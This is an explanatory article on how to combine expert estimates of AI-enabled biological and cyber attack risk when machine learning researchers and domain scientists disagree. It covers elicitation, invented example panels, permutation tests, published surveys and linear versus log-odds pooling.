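# Combining AI risk estimates when experts disagree along disciplinary lines

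## What is being combined when experts split by discipline

A risk model of an AI-enabled attack calculates how a hazard, such as an AI system that can write malicious code or help with laboratory work, could lead to a harm, such as money lost or deaths per year. For most steps in the calculation, nobody has enough data to work out the probabilities, so modellers ask experts from different fields. Machine learning researchers study what AI systems can do. Domain scientists, such as virologists, biosecurity specialists and offensive security specialists, are experts in the field where the harm would occur. The two groups sometimes give very different estimates. A single average can hide this disagreement, or can depend on how many experts of each kind took part.

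Regulators have said little about how to handle this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend that developers of advanced AI assess systemic risks, but leave most of the method open.

### Why the models rest on expert judgement

Ideally a modeller would test each step of an attack under realistic conditions, or estimate its frequency from past incidents. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that neither works for AI because there are too few incidents and close-to-real testing is intractable. There are many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but they measure only what a system can do. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, not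 risks in themselves. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on attackers' motives and skills and on targets' defences.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts when data are scarce. The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process in the experts' "domain of expertise". That last condition is easy to meet when an analyst asks a hydrologist about a dam, but much harder for AI risk, where a question can span two domains.

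*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies inside the range. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and may revise their numbers, and the analyst aggregates only the second round. The discussion may correct disagreements that arise because an expert misread the question or had not heard of a relevant incident, so a gap between fields that remains afterward probably has deeper causes.

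Elicited judgement is still not data. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science, and acknowledges in the abstract of a companion paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, that some topics have no experts with a basis for informed prediction. The case for asking experts anyway is that some policy decisions must be made before conclusive evidence arrives. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal elicitation as one of the only options in that situation.

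### Nodes

Modellers rarely ask experts the whole question at once. They break it into nodes, which are steps or quantities in a risk model that each need their own estimate. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues start with four: the number of actors who might attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then split the probability of success into smaller steps until an expert can plausibly estimate each one.

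A biological example comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research nonprofit GovAI on epidemics caused by lone attackers. The model has six parameters:

- how many people of a given educational background there are;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share of those the authorities would catch or stop;
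- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to take off into an epidemic;
- how many people would die if it did.

Hardly anyone is an expert on all six. Estimating the second requires knowledge of laboratory biology, the third policing and screening, the fourth terrorism studies, and the fifth epidemiology. In the scenario where AI systems coach people through both laboratory work and planning, Righetti raises only two of the six, the share who could make a virus and the share who would try.

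When an attack needs every step to succeed, the probabilities multiply. For a two-step attack:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did)

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ask experts to estimate the probability that each step of a cyberattack succeeds, assuming that the previous step has succeeded and that the attacker has an AI system of a stated ability. An expert who forgets that the previous step is assumed to have succeeded, and gives the overall success rate of attacks, counts the early failures twice. To represent more complicated dependencies, modellers use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from parent nodes to the child nodes whose probabilities depend on them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks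 for setting risk limits.

Splitting a question into steps also makes more work for the experts. A single ransomware model in the cyber study had ten nodes to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Results from a panel this small depend a lot on who happens to say yes. Another problem, which Murray and colleagues observe, is that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, in which case the product of their answers describes no coherent scenario. This is presumably more likely when the experts trained in different fields.

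### One question, two fields

A typical elicitation question in Murray and colleagues' method is roughly: if a certain coding task is the hardest an AI system can solve, how likely is a cybercrime group with full access to that system to develop a given type of malware?

This question has a machine learning part and a security part. The expert has to infer from one test task what else the system can do, as the researchers explicitly encourage, and then judge what currently stops such a group from writing the malware and whether the AI system would remove that obstacle. Biological questions also combine two parts in this way. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, first as a baseline and then supposing that AI systems had reached certain abilities,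 such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The gap between the two estimates measures uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance or scale of success due to AI.

The obvious remedy is to ask people who know both halves. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought such people were necessary for meaningful estimates but very rare. Murray and colleagues also look for them, and estimate that one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. When there aren't enough of them, a panel will include people who each know one half well and have to guess at the other. Those guesses may well follow the general outlook of each person's own field, in which case the answers will cluster by field.

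### An invented panel, with odds and log-odds

In this invented example, sixteen experts estimate the annual probability of a particular AI-enabled biological attack. Twelve are biosecurity scientists who each say 0.2%, and four are machine learning researchers who each say 5%.

| Invented panel | Experts | Probability per year | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity scientists | 12 | 0.2% | 1 to 499 | −6.21 |
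| Machine learning researchers | 4 | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |

The last two columns restate the probabilities as odds and log-odds, because some methods of combining expert estimates work on those scales. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). The biosecurity scientists' odds are 0.002 / 0.998, or 1 to 499, and the machine learning researchers' are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives ln(1/499) ≈ −6.21 and ln(1/19) ≈ −2.94. Log-odds are 0 for an even chance, positive for likelier events and negative for less likely ones. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds x back to a probability.

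Log-odds are useful because plain probabilities understate differences between rare events. The two groups are 4.8 percentage points apart, the same distance as between 50% and 54.8%. Few people would call 50% versus 54.8% a serious disagreement, but the groups' estimates differ by a factor of 25. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the groups is 3.27, while the gap between 50% and 54.8% is about 0.19. A bell curve drawn around 0.2% on the probability scale can also easily extend below zero, which is impossible for a probability. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no floor or ceiling.

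### Scatter and split

Experts split by discipline when their estimates differ more between fields than within them. Most disagreement among experts has nothing to do with discipline. They have read different papers, or some are naturally more cautious than others.

Suppose instead that three of the twelve biosecurity scientists and one of the four machine learning researchers on the invented panel say 5%, and everyone else says 0.2%. There are still twelve low estimates and four high ones, but now a quarter of each field gives the high estimate. The two fields have the same average, and knowing an expert's field does not help predict their estimate. Any average that ignores the experts' fields will be the same for both versions of the panel, even though the original panel splits by discipline and this one shows only ordinary scatter.

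Statisticians describe the difference by splitting each expert's answer, usually in log-odds, into three parts:

expert's answer = overall mean + the field's deviation from that mean + the expert's deviation from the field

Within-group variance is the variance of the last part, or how widely experts spread around the mean of their own field. Between-group variance is the variance of the middle part, or how widely the fields' means spread around the overall mean. All of the disagreement lies between groups in the original panel and within groups in the reshuffled panel, and real panels fall somewhere in between.

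Statistical models with this layered structure are called hierarchical, and researchers have used them on expert judgement for some time. Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, separated two levels of variation in a food safety problem and three in a study of how long doctoral students take to submit their theses. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) groups forecasters, for instance by how expert they say they are, and gives each group a shared bias term. In Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, experts can be grouped by the reasons they give for their numbers. Job titles are therefore only one way to group experts. A virologist may belong with a programmer who reasons the same way rather than with another virologist who reasons differently.

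The layering also affects how much evidence a group's agreement provides. Two experts from one field share that field's deviation, so their answers are correlated. If B is the between-group variance and W the within-group variance, the correlation is B / (B + W). When W is zero, the correlation is 1, and we can predict the estimates of all twelve biosecurity scientists from any one of them. The twelve may have investigated the matter separately and reached the same figure, or they may have all taken it from the same few papers. We cannot tell which from the estimates alone, and Wilson and colleagues note that members of a subgroup often do share experience, knowledge and lines of reasoning. They also raise the related concern that a subgroup with more members present can dominate the combined result.

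### An invented model with two nodes

Each member of the panel answers one question with one number. In a second invented example, the experts disagree about a chain of two probabilities. The first node is the probability that attackers get useful help from an AI system, and the second is the probability that their attempt succeeds given that help.

| Invented two-node model | Attackers get useful help | The attempt then succeeds |
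|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Biologists | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The researchers' numbers multiply to 0.16 and the biologists' to 0.004. A fourfold gap at the first node and a tenfold gap at the second produce a fortyfold gap in the result, so moderate differences can compound even in a very short chain. The fields differ more at the second node when measured by the ratio of probabilities, but slightly more at the first when measured in log-odds (2.77 against 2.51).

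Estimating either node takes knowledge from both disciplines. Machine learning researchers seem the natural choice for the first, which concerns what AI systems provide, and biologists for the second. But whether the help counts as useful depends on what holds attackers back in the laboratory, which is a biological question, and whether the attempt then succeeds depends partly on how good the help was.

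### Four responses to a split

An analyst who has numbers like these can do one of four things:

- Pool everyone equally. Each expert gets the same weight whatever their field, and the analyst averages either the probabilities themselves (a linear pool) or their log-odds, turning the result back into a probability (a log-odds pool).
- Weight by discipline. The analyst first combines the answers inside each field and then gives each field a chosen share of the total, so that the number of people who attended from each no longer decides the outcome.
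- Treat the split as model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which account of how the harm comes about is right, as opposed to the values inside one account. Each discipline's answers then form a rival account, which the analyst runs through the whole chain of nodes and to which the analyst assigns a probability of being correct.
- Report the estimates separately. The analyst publishes one result per discipline and leaves the combining, if there is to be any, to whoever makes the decision.

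## What surveys show about the split

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks machine learning researchers and domain scientists the same question about a biological or cyber attack and compares their answers. This gap is awkward because all four responses start from a panel that splits by discipline. Researchers have made some similar comparisons, but the results are mixed. They have compared computer scientists with economists and policy experts, biologists with generalist forecasters, and two small groups of cybersecurity experts with each other.

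### Computer scientists, economists and policy experts

The largest comparison by field comes from a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Most questions concern how fast AI will improve and spread. For example, the median expert predicted that 18% of US work hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030.

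Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts were small and rarely statistically significant. The panel was big enough that a large gap between fields would probably have shown up. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. For example, a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to generate more than half of the 2040 sales revenue from newly approved US drugs, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

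For questions where experts gave a range as well as a best guess, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% to disagreement between experts. That 51% includes any disagreement between fields, but the fields barely differed, so most of it is presumably disagreement within fields.

This counts against the idea that computer scientists form a separate camp on AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about attacks. None of the four groups consisted of biologists or security specialists, and the institute chose panellists policymakers were likely to consult about AI. A virologist who has hardly thought about AI may answer quite differently from a policy expert who works on it every day.

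In May and June 2026, the same panel answered questions about harm, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public gave 35%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, gave 70%.

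The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2031. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The institute's summary gives one median across all experts for each of these questions. Breaking the cybercrime forecasts down by field would take little work and would partly test for a split, although the panel has no separate group of security specialists.

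### Biologists and generalist forecasters

Surveys of biological risk usually compare domain scientists with superforecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, compared 46 experts with 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, with thirteen scenarios for what AI systems could do.

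The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI systems could match the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their systems against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but its summary gives no separate numbers for them.

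Domain scientists and outsiders roughly agreed here, but the outsiders were forecasters and the experts all came from the biological side. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only.

The wording of the question may also have kept the groups' estimates close. The scenario stated what AI could do, so participants didn't have to judge how fast AI is improving, which is the part biologists know least about. When the institute asked about timing, most participants expected AI systems to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. When a question doesn't state what AI can do, each expert has to forecast it, and machine learning researchers might give very different forecasts from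 biologists.

A smaller comparison had a similar result. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model of lone-attacker epidemics and estimated the yearly deaths themselves. The two groups' medians were similar, and all the reviewers were highly uncertain.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 found a larger gap. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers recruited 170 people, about half superforecasters and half subject-matter experts. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their answers in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and could then revise their forecasts.

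Participants answered the questions about catastrophes from pathogens outside this main part, before and after the tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction than biorisk experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that, by 2100, engineered pathogens would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Only 14 experts answered before the tournament and 7 afterwards, compared with 89 and 73 superforecasters. The organisers had also found some of the experts through their work on existential and catastrophic risk, so the group does not represent biorisk experts in general.

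Recruitment may explain why the tournament found a gap and the 2025 study did not. For the 2025 study, the institute looked for experts at highly ranked molecular biology laboratories and an engineering biology consortium, and at AI biosecurity workshops and think tanks. The severity of the event may matter too. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people has historical precedents, while one that kills a tenth of humanity within five years has hardly any, so people's general outlook can influence their answers more.

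### A large panel that pools the fields

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

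One of the 24 risks combined cyberattacks with the development or use of weapons. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts on average gave this risk a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the average was 12%. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates can fall far outside it. Saeri and colleagues note that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

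The estimates cover the panel as a whole, with no breakdown by background. A breakdown would be hard to interpret anyway, because experts rated only the risks they felt knowledgeable about. A machine learning researcher who felt unqualified to judge weapons, for example, would have left no estimate to compare with a weapons specialist's. The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

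Another difficulty is that the category is broad, so experts may picture different events. A security specialist might think of financial losses from malware, and a biologist of deaths from an engineered virus. If both answered 21%, their agreement would mean very little. An observed split could also arise from this difference in interpretation.

One result in the study hints that people judge their own subject differently from other people's. Every expert, whatever their knowledge, could name the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th among the risks they named, but 20th in the severity ratings from people who claimed relevant expertise. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may stand out more, or that experts may be weighing concerns that the severity scale misses. Their data are public, so others could look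 for a disciplinary split if the files record each expert's background.

### Cybersecurity experts among themselves

Even within one field, experts can disagree so much that a difference between fields would be hard to see. All nine participants in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues were cybersecurity experts. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, yearly attempts per attacker and the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities.

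Part of this is a matter of scale. If one expert says 10 groups would attempt an attack and another says 1,000, they differ by a factor of 100. Two experts who put a probability at 30% and 90% also disagree strongly, but only by a factor of three, because a probability cannot go above 1. The difference in scale still affects the result, because the model multiplies quantities and probabilities, so a disagreement about the number of attackers changes the estimated losses by the same factor.

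Murray and colleagues also found that the experts' estimates of uplift varied more when the AI system could solve a harder benchmark task, so they disagreed most about the most capable systems. A disciplinary split would probably have the largest effect when experts estimate quantities or assess advanced AI, but ordinary variation among experts is also most likely to hide the split in those cases.

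Jackson and colleagues mention that human expert groups diverge on cybersecurity questions, but they give no figures. They may mean an earlier pilot that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran for the nonprofit SaferAI and reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The experts answered the malware question described earlier, assuming that a given security puzzle was the hardest task the AI system could solve. They were told that the probability without AI was 25%. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five puzzles and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

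The organisers divided the experts into two discussion groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and including members from the public and private sectors in each. The groups nonetheless diverged. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the two groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five puzzles. Group A came to see solving hard puzzles as a large advantage for criminals, while Group B came to see it as a poor guide to real malware work.

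The organisers had not sorted anyone by discipline, but a reader who saw only the two averages, labelled "machine learning" and "security", would take them for a clear disciplinary split.

Lorenz and Fritz's own experiments cast doubt on using language models to stand in for a missing discipline. They asked models to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and an AI security researcher. On the ransomware questions, different personas running on the same model differed by only 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points. Differences between simulated specialists may therefore reflect the choice of model more than how real disciplines disagree.

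### Testing a panel for a split

An analyst with individual answers and a field for each expert can check for a split directly. One useful number is the share of variance between fields:

share = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (x_i − m)²

Here x_i is one expert's answer, usually in log-odds, m is the mean of the whole panel, m_g is the mean of field g, and n_g is the number of experts in that field. The numerator sums over fields and the denominator over experts. The share is 0 when all the fields have the same mean and 1 when everyone within each field agrees but the fields differ.

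On the invented panel of twelve biosecurity scientists and four machine learning researchers, the share is 100% in the original version and zero in the reshuffled one. If three of the four machine learning researchers and one of the twelve biosecurity scientists say 5%, and everyone else says 0.2%, the share is 44%.

Even if experts' fields have no bearing on their answers, differences between fields will account for some of the variance in those answers by chance. For N experts in G fields, the average share is (G − 1) / (N − 1). With two fields, that is about 7% for sixteen experts and 17% for seven.

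A permutation test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between the fields' mean answers. The analyst keeps the answers fixed, shuffles the field labels among the experts, and recalculates the gap. The analyst repeats this for every possible shuffle, or for a few thousand random ones if there are too many. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that randomly assigned labels would rarely produce such a gap.

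There are 1,820 ways to label four of the invented panel's sixteen experts "machine learning". Only one labels exactly the four who said 5%, so the p-value for the original panel is 1/1,820, or about 0.05%. In the intermediate case, 49 of the 1,820 ways produce a gap at least as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 2.7%. The reshuffled panel has a gap of zero, so all 1,820 ways produce a gap at least as large, and the p-value is 100%.

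Murray and colleagues published the individual estimates from the malware pilot, so the same calculation works on real answers. The table gives estimates for the two easiest puzzles.

| Expert | Group | Puzzle 1, before discussion | Puzzle 2, before discussion | Puzzle 2, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | A | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| 3 | A | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | A | 27% | 42% | 45% |
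| 5 | B | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| 6 | B | 75% | 25.1% | 28% |
| 7 | B | 25.5% | 30% | 28% |

These probabilities are far enough from 0 and 1 that percentage points work about as well as log-odds. Before any discussion of the puzzles, group membership accounted for only 12% of the variance, less than random grouping would produce on average. Of the 35 ways to divide seven experts into groups of four and three, 24 give a gap between group means at least as large as the actual one. Group B had the higher mean then only because one member said 75%, and that expert went down to 30% after discussion.

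The experts discussed the first puzzle within their groups before making their first estimates for the second. Everyone in Group A now gave a higher estimate than everyone in Group B. The share of variance between groups was 65%, and only 2 of the 35 divisions gave a gap as large. After the experts discussed the second puzzle, the gap between the group means narrowed slightly, from 15.6 to 13.8 points, but estimates within the groups converged faster, so the between-group share rose to 83%.

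A study with seven people and two puzzles is too small to prove that discussion caused the groups to separate, although Murray and colleagues also attribute the divergence to each group converging on its own line of reasoning. If they are right, an analyst who has biologists and machine learning researchers discuss a question in separate rooms may create much of the split that the analyst later measures. The main part of the 2022 tournament initially separated experts and superforecasters in this way. It is safer to compare the answers that experts give before any discussion, or to mix the disciplines in each room.

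Shuffling individual labels is also no longer valid after experts have held discussions in separate rooms. The test assumes that each expert's answer is independent, which is not true of experts who have just persuaded one another. The units to shuffle are then the rooms, and two rooms are too few for a meaningful test.

### Small groups and selective recruitment

In small panels, even a perfect split can fail the test. For the fourth puzzle, the pilot's published estimates come from five experts, three in Group A and two in Group B. Group A's first estimates ranged from 40% to 60%, and Group B's were 32% and 35%, so the groups did not overlap. But there are only ten ways to divide five people into groups of three and two, so the p-value cannot be lower than 10%. If gaps in either direction count, the lowest possible p-value is also 10% for two groups of three, and 2.9% for two groups of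 four.

Those minimums apply when the fields' estimates don't overlap at all. When the typical gap between fields is about as large as the standard deviation within them, a study needs roughly 17 experts from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. For a gap half that size, it needs about 64 from each. The cyber studies had seven and nine participants in total, and finding no significant difference in a panel that small is almost no evidence that the fields agree.

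Testing many questions creates the opposite problem. The ransomware study had 50 estimates per expert. If an analyst tested each one separately, two or three would probably have p-values below 5% even if the fields held identical views. The analyst would do better to choose one or two nodes in advance, or to test the final result of the risk model.

The analyst should also decide in advance who belongs to which field. In the July 2025 study, 27 experts, more than half of the total, reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. An analyst comparing the two fields could count these experts in either one or leave them out, and each choice might give a different result.

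Selective recruitment is harder to deal with because the test covers only the people who took part. Suppose machine learning researchers and biosecurity scientists hold the same range of views, with a quarter of each field saying 5% and the rest 0.2%. An organiser invites biosecurity scientists through a professional society and machine learning researchers through a mailing list for people worried about AI. The panel could easily end up with twelve scientists who say 0.2% and four researchers who say 5%. The p-value would still be 1/1,820 because the two groups on the panel do differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two fields differ.

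Real panels are open to this kind of distortion. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public self-nomination form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most virologists with no record in AI would have been ineligible, so the panel could not have shown how such people differ from machine learning researchers.

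To settle the matter, survey designers could invite people from a defined list in each field, such as recent authors at the main conferences, publish each field's response rate, and ask respondents how much they had worked on AI risk before. Analysts could then compare biologists and machine learning researchers with similar involvement to see whether a gap remained.

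## Giving every expert equal weight

The simplest way to combine estimates from a split panel is to average them, giving every expert equal weight whatever their field. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, call this the most common method in applied work. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, for example, uses equal weights.

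### The case for one expert, one vote

Equal weights spare the analyst from defending a particular choice of weights. An analyst who counts a virologist twice as heavily as a programmer has to explain why the right number is two and not three, and people who dislike the result will attack the explanation. Equal weights are also easy to check, since anyone with the list of answers can redo the calculation in a minute. Counting each expert once is also the most literal way to summarise a panel, and Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, write that a combined distribution can ideally be viewed as a summary of the current state of expert opinion.

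The average also comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any estimates x_i with mean m, and any true value t:

(m − t)² = average of (x_i − t)² − average of (x_i − m)²

The left side is the squared error of the mean. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual experts, and the second is the variance of their estimates, which is never negative. For a yes-or-no event, t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By this measure, the mean is therefore at least as accurate as a randomly chosen expert is on average, and its advantage grows with disagreement. This holds for any panel, including one that splits by discipline. But it compares the mean only with a random member of the panel, not with other ways of combining the same answers.

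### The evidence for simple averages

Forecasting researchers have made that second comparison many times. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of this work. It starts with the statistician Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition in 1906. The average guess was very close to the true weight, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of it.

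A plain average of forecasts often beats unequal weights that should in theory do better, a finding known as the "forecast combination puzzle". *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the name to a 2004 paper by James Stock and Mark Watson. The economists John Bates and Clive Granger derived unequal weights of this kind in 1969 to minimise the variance of the combined error. The weights depend on how large each forecaster's errors usually are and on how closely the errors of each pair of forecasters move together.

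Much of the evidence comes from contests in which statistical methods forecast thousands of data series. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average of the methods outperformed the individual methods in the first M-competition, which used 1,001 series. In the later M4 contest, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series.

The results for human forecasters are similar. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few schemes beat the equal-weight average for economic growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but after correcting for the number of schemes tried, the paper warned against assuming that the gains would last.

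Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, ran a similar test on the equivalent US survey from 2000 to mid-2025. They applied three established ways of setting weights from past accuracy to forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. In eight of the nine cases the weighted forecast was less accurate than the simple mean, usually by 5% or less but once by 48%. On Walmart sales data the same three methods beat the mean in 13 of 15 comparisons, by between 0.1% and 4.2%.

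Su and colleagues propose a method that beat the mean in both settings, by 2.5% to 5.7% on the economic data. It weights forecasts by past accuracy and reduces the weight of those far from the centre of the group. On a panel that splits by discipline, this reduction would give the smaller discipline even less influence than its headcount does.

One explanation of the puzzle is that equal weights don't have to be estimated. For sixteen forecasters, Bates and Granger's formula needs 136 variances and covariances, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* explains that weights estimated from limited data can end up further from the ideal ones than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that noise in the underlying forecasts can easily swamp even large differences due to the weights. Weights for AI-enabled attacks are extremely hard to estimate because there are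 so few past incidents. An analyst could only score experts on other questions, which has its own difficulties.

### How far the evidence carries over

Growth is measured every quarter and sales every day, but the attacks in a risk model may never happen. The closest evidence comes from one-off events, and it is less favourable to simple averages. Hanea and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining probabilities on three datasets. One came from a workshop where 25 people judged whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. The other two covered 155 and 304 geopolitical events from a US intelligence forecasting tournament. The simple mean and the median were consistently among the worst performers, and a mean pushed towards 0 or 1 was among the best.

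The differences were small, however. On the replication data, the average Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across all the methods. Hanea and colleagues also tuned the winning method on the datasets they used to test it, which an analyst can't do when the outcomes are unknown.

None of these datasets is about rare events. Between 19% and 52% of the events happened or claims were true, whereas the experts on the invented panel give 0.2% or 5%. Squared error barely distinguishes between forecasts this low. In a year without an attack, a forecast of 1.4% has a squared error of about 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.45% about 0.00002, so it would take a very long record to show which was better.

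A further limitation, which matters more when experts split by discipline, is that these studies examine only how to weight a given set of forecasters. Wang and colleagues stress that a simple average does well only if the forecasts in it are reasonably accurate and diverse, ideally with errors on opposite sides of the truth so that they cancel. An organiser therefore can't use the finding that equal weights are hard to beat to decide how many virologists to invite.

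### Three averages

"Equal weight" still leaves a choice of formula. For N experts with probabilities p_1 to p_N, the linear pool is the ordinary mean:

linear pool = (1/N) Σ p_i

The median is the middle answer when the analyst sorts all of them by size, or the midpoint of the two middle answers when N is even. The log-odds pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back:

x = (1/N) Σ ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)), and log-odds pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

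*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a general formula that covers both pools. The formula transforms each probability, takes the mean of the results, and reverses the transformation. The linear pool is the case with no transformation.

For the invented panel of twelve biosecurity scientists and four machine learning researchers, the linear pool is (12 × 0.2% + 4 × 5%) / 16 = 1.4%. The median is 0.2%, because the eighth and ninth lowest answers both come from biosecurity scientists. The mean log-odds are (12 × −6.21 + 4 × −2.94) / 16 ≈ −5.40, so the log-odds pool is about 0.45%. These three standard formulas all weight the experts equally, but their results differ by up to a factor of seven.

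High estimates dominate the linear pool when the event is rare. The four machine learning researchers contribute 1.25 of its 1.4 percentage points. The log-odds pool responds much more to very low estimates. If one biosecurity scientist lowered their estimate from 0.2% to one in a billion, the linear pool would still round to 1.4%, but the log-odds pool would fall from 0.45% to 0.18%. A single answer of zero would make the log-odds pool zero, so analysts raise such answers slightly before pooling.

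An advantage of the linear pool is that its estimates for the parts of a risk add up to its estimate for the whole. Suppose the biosecurity scientists divide their 0.2% into 0.19% for an attack with a virus and 0.01% for one with a bacterium, while the machine learning researchers divide their 5% into 0.1% and 4.9%. Linear pools of the two parts are about 0.17% and 1.23%, which sum to 1.4%, the same as the linear pool of the undivided estimates. Log-odds pools of the parts are about 0.16% and 0.05%, which sum to 0.21%, less than half of the 0.45% from pooling the undivided estimates. The log-odds pool can therefore depend on how the modeller divides up the question, and so can the median.

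The log-odds pool handles new evidence more consistently than the linear pool. Suppose a laboratory study convinces every expert to multiply their odds by ten. The linear pool is 10.1% if the experts update before the analyst pools their estimates, but 12.4% if the analyst pools first and then multiplies the pooled odds by ten. The log-odds pool is 4.3% in either order, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor adds the same amount to each expert's log-odds, and so to their average.

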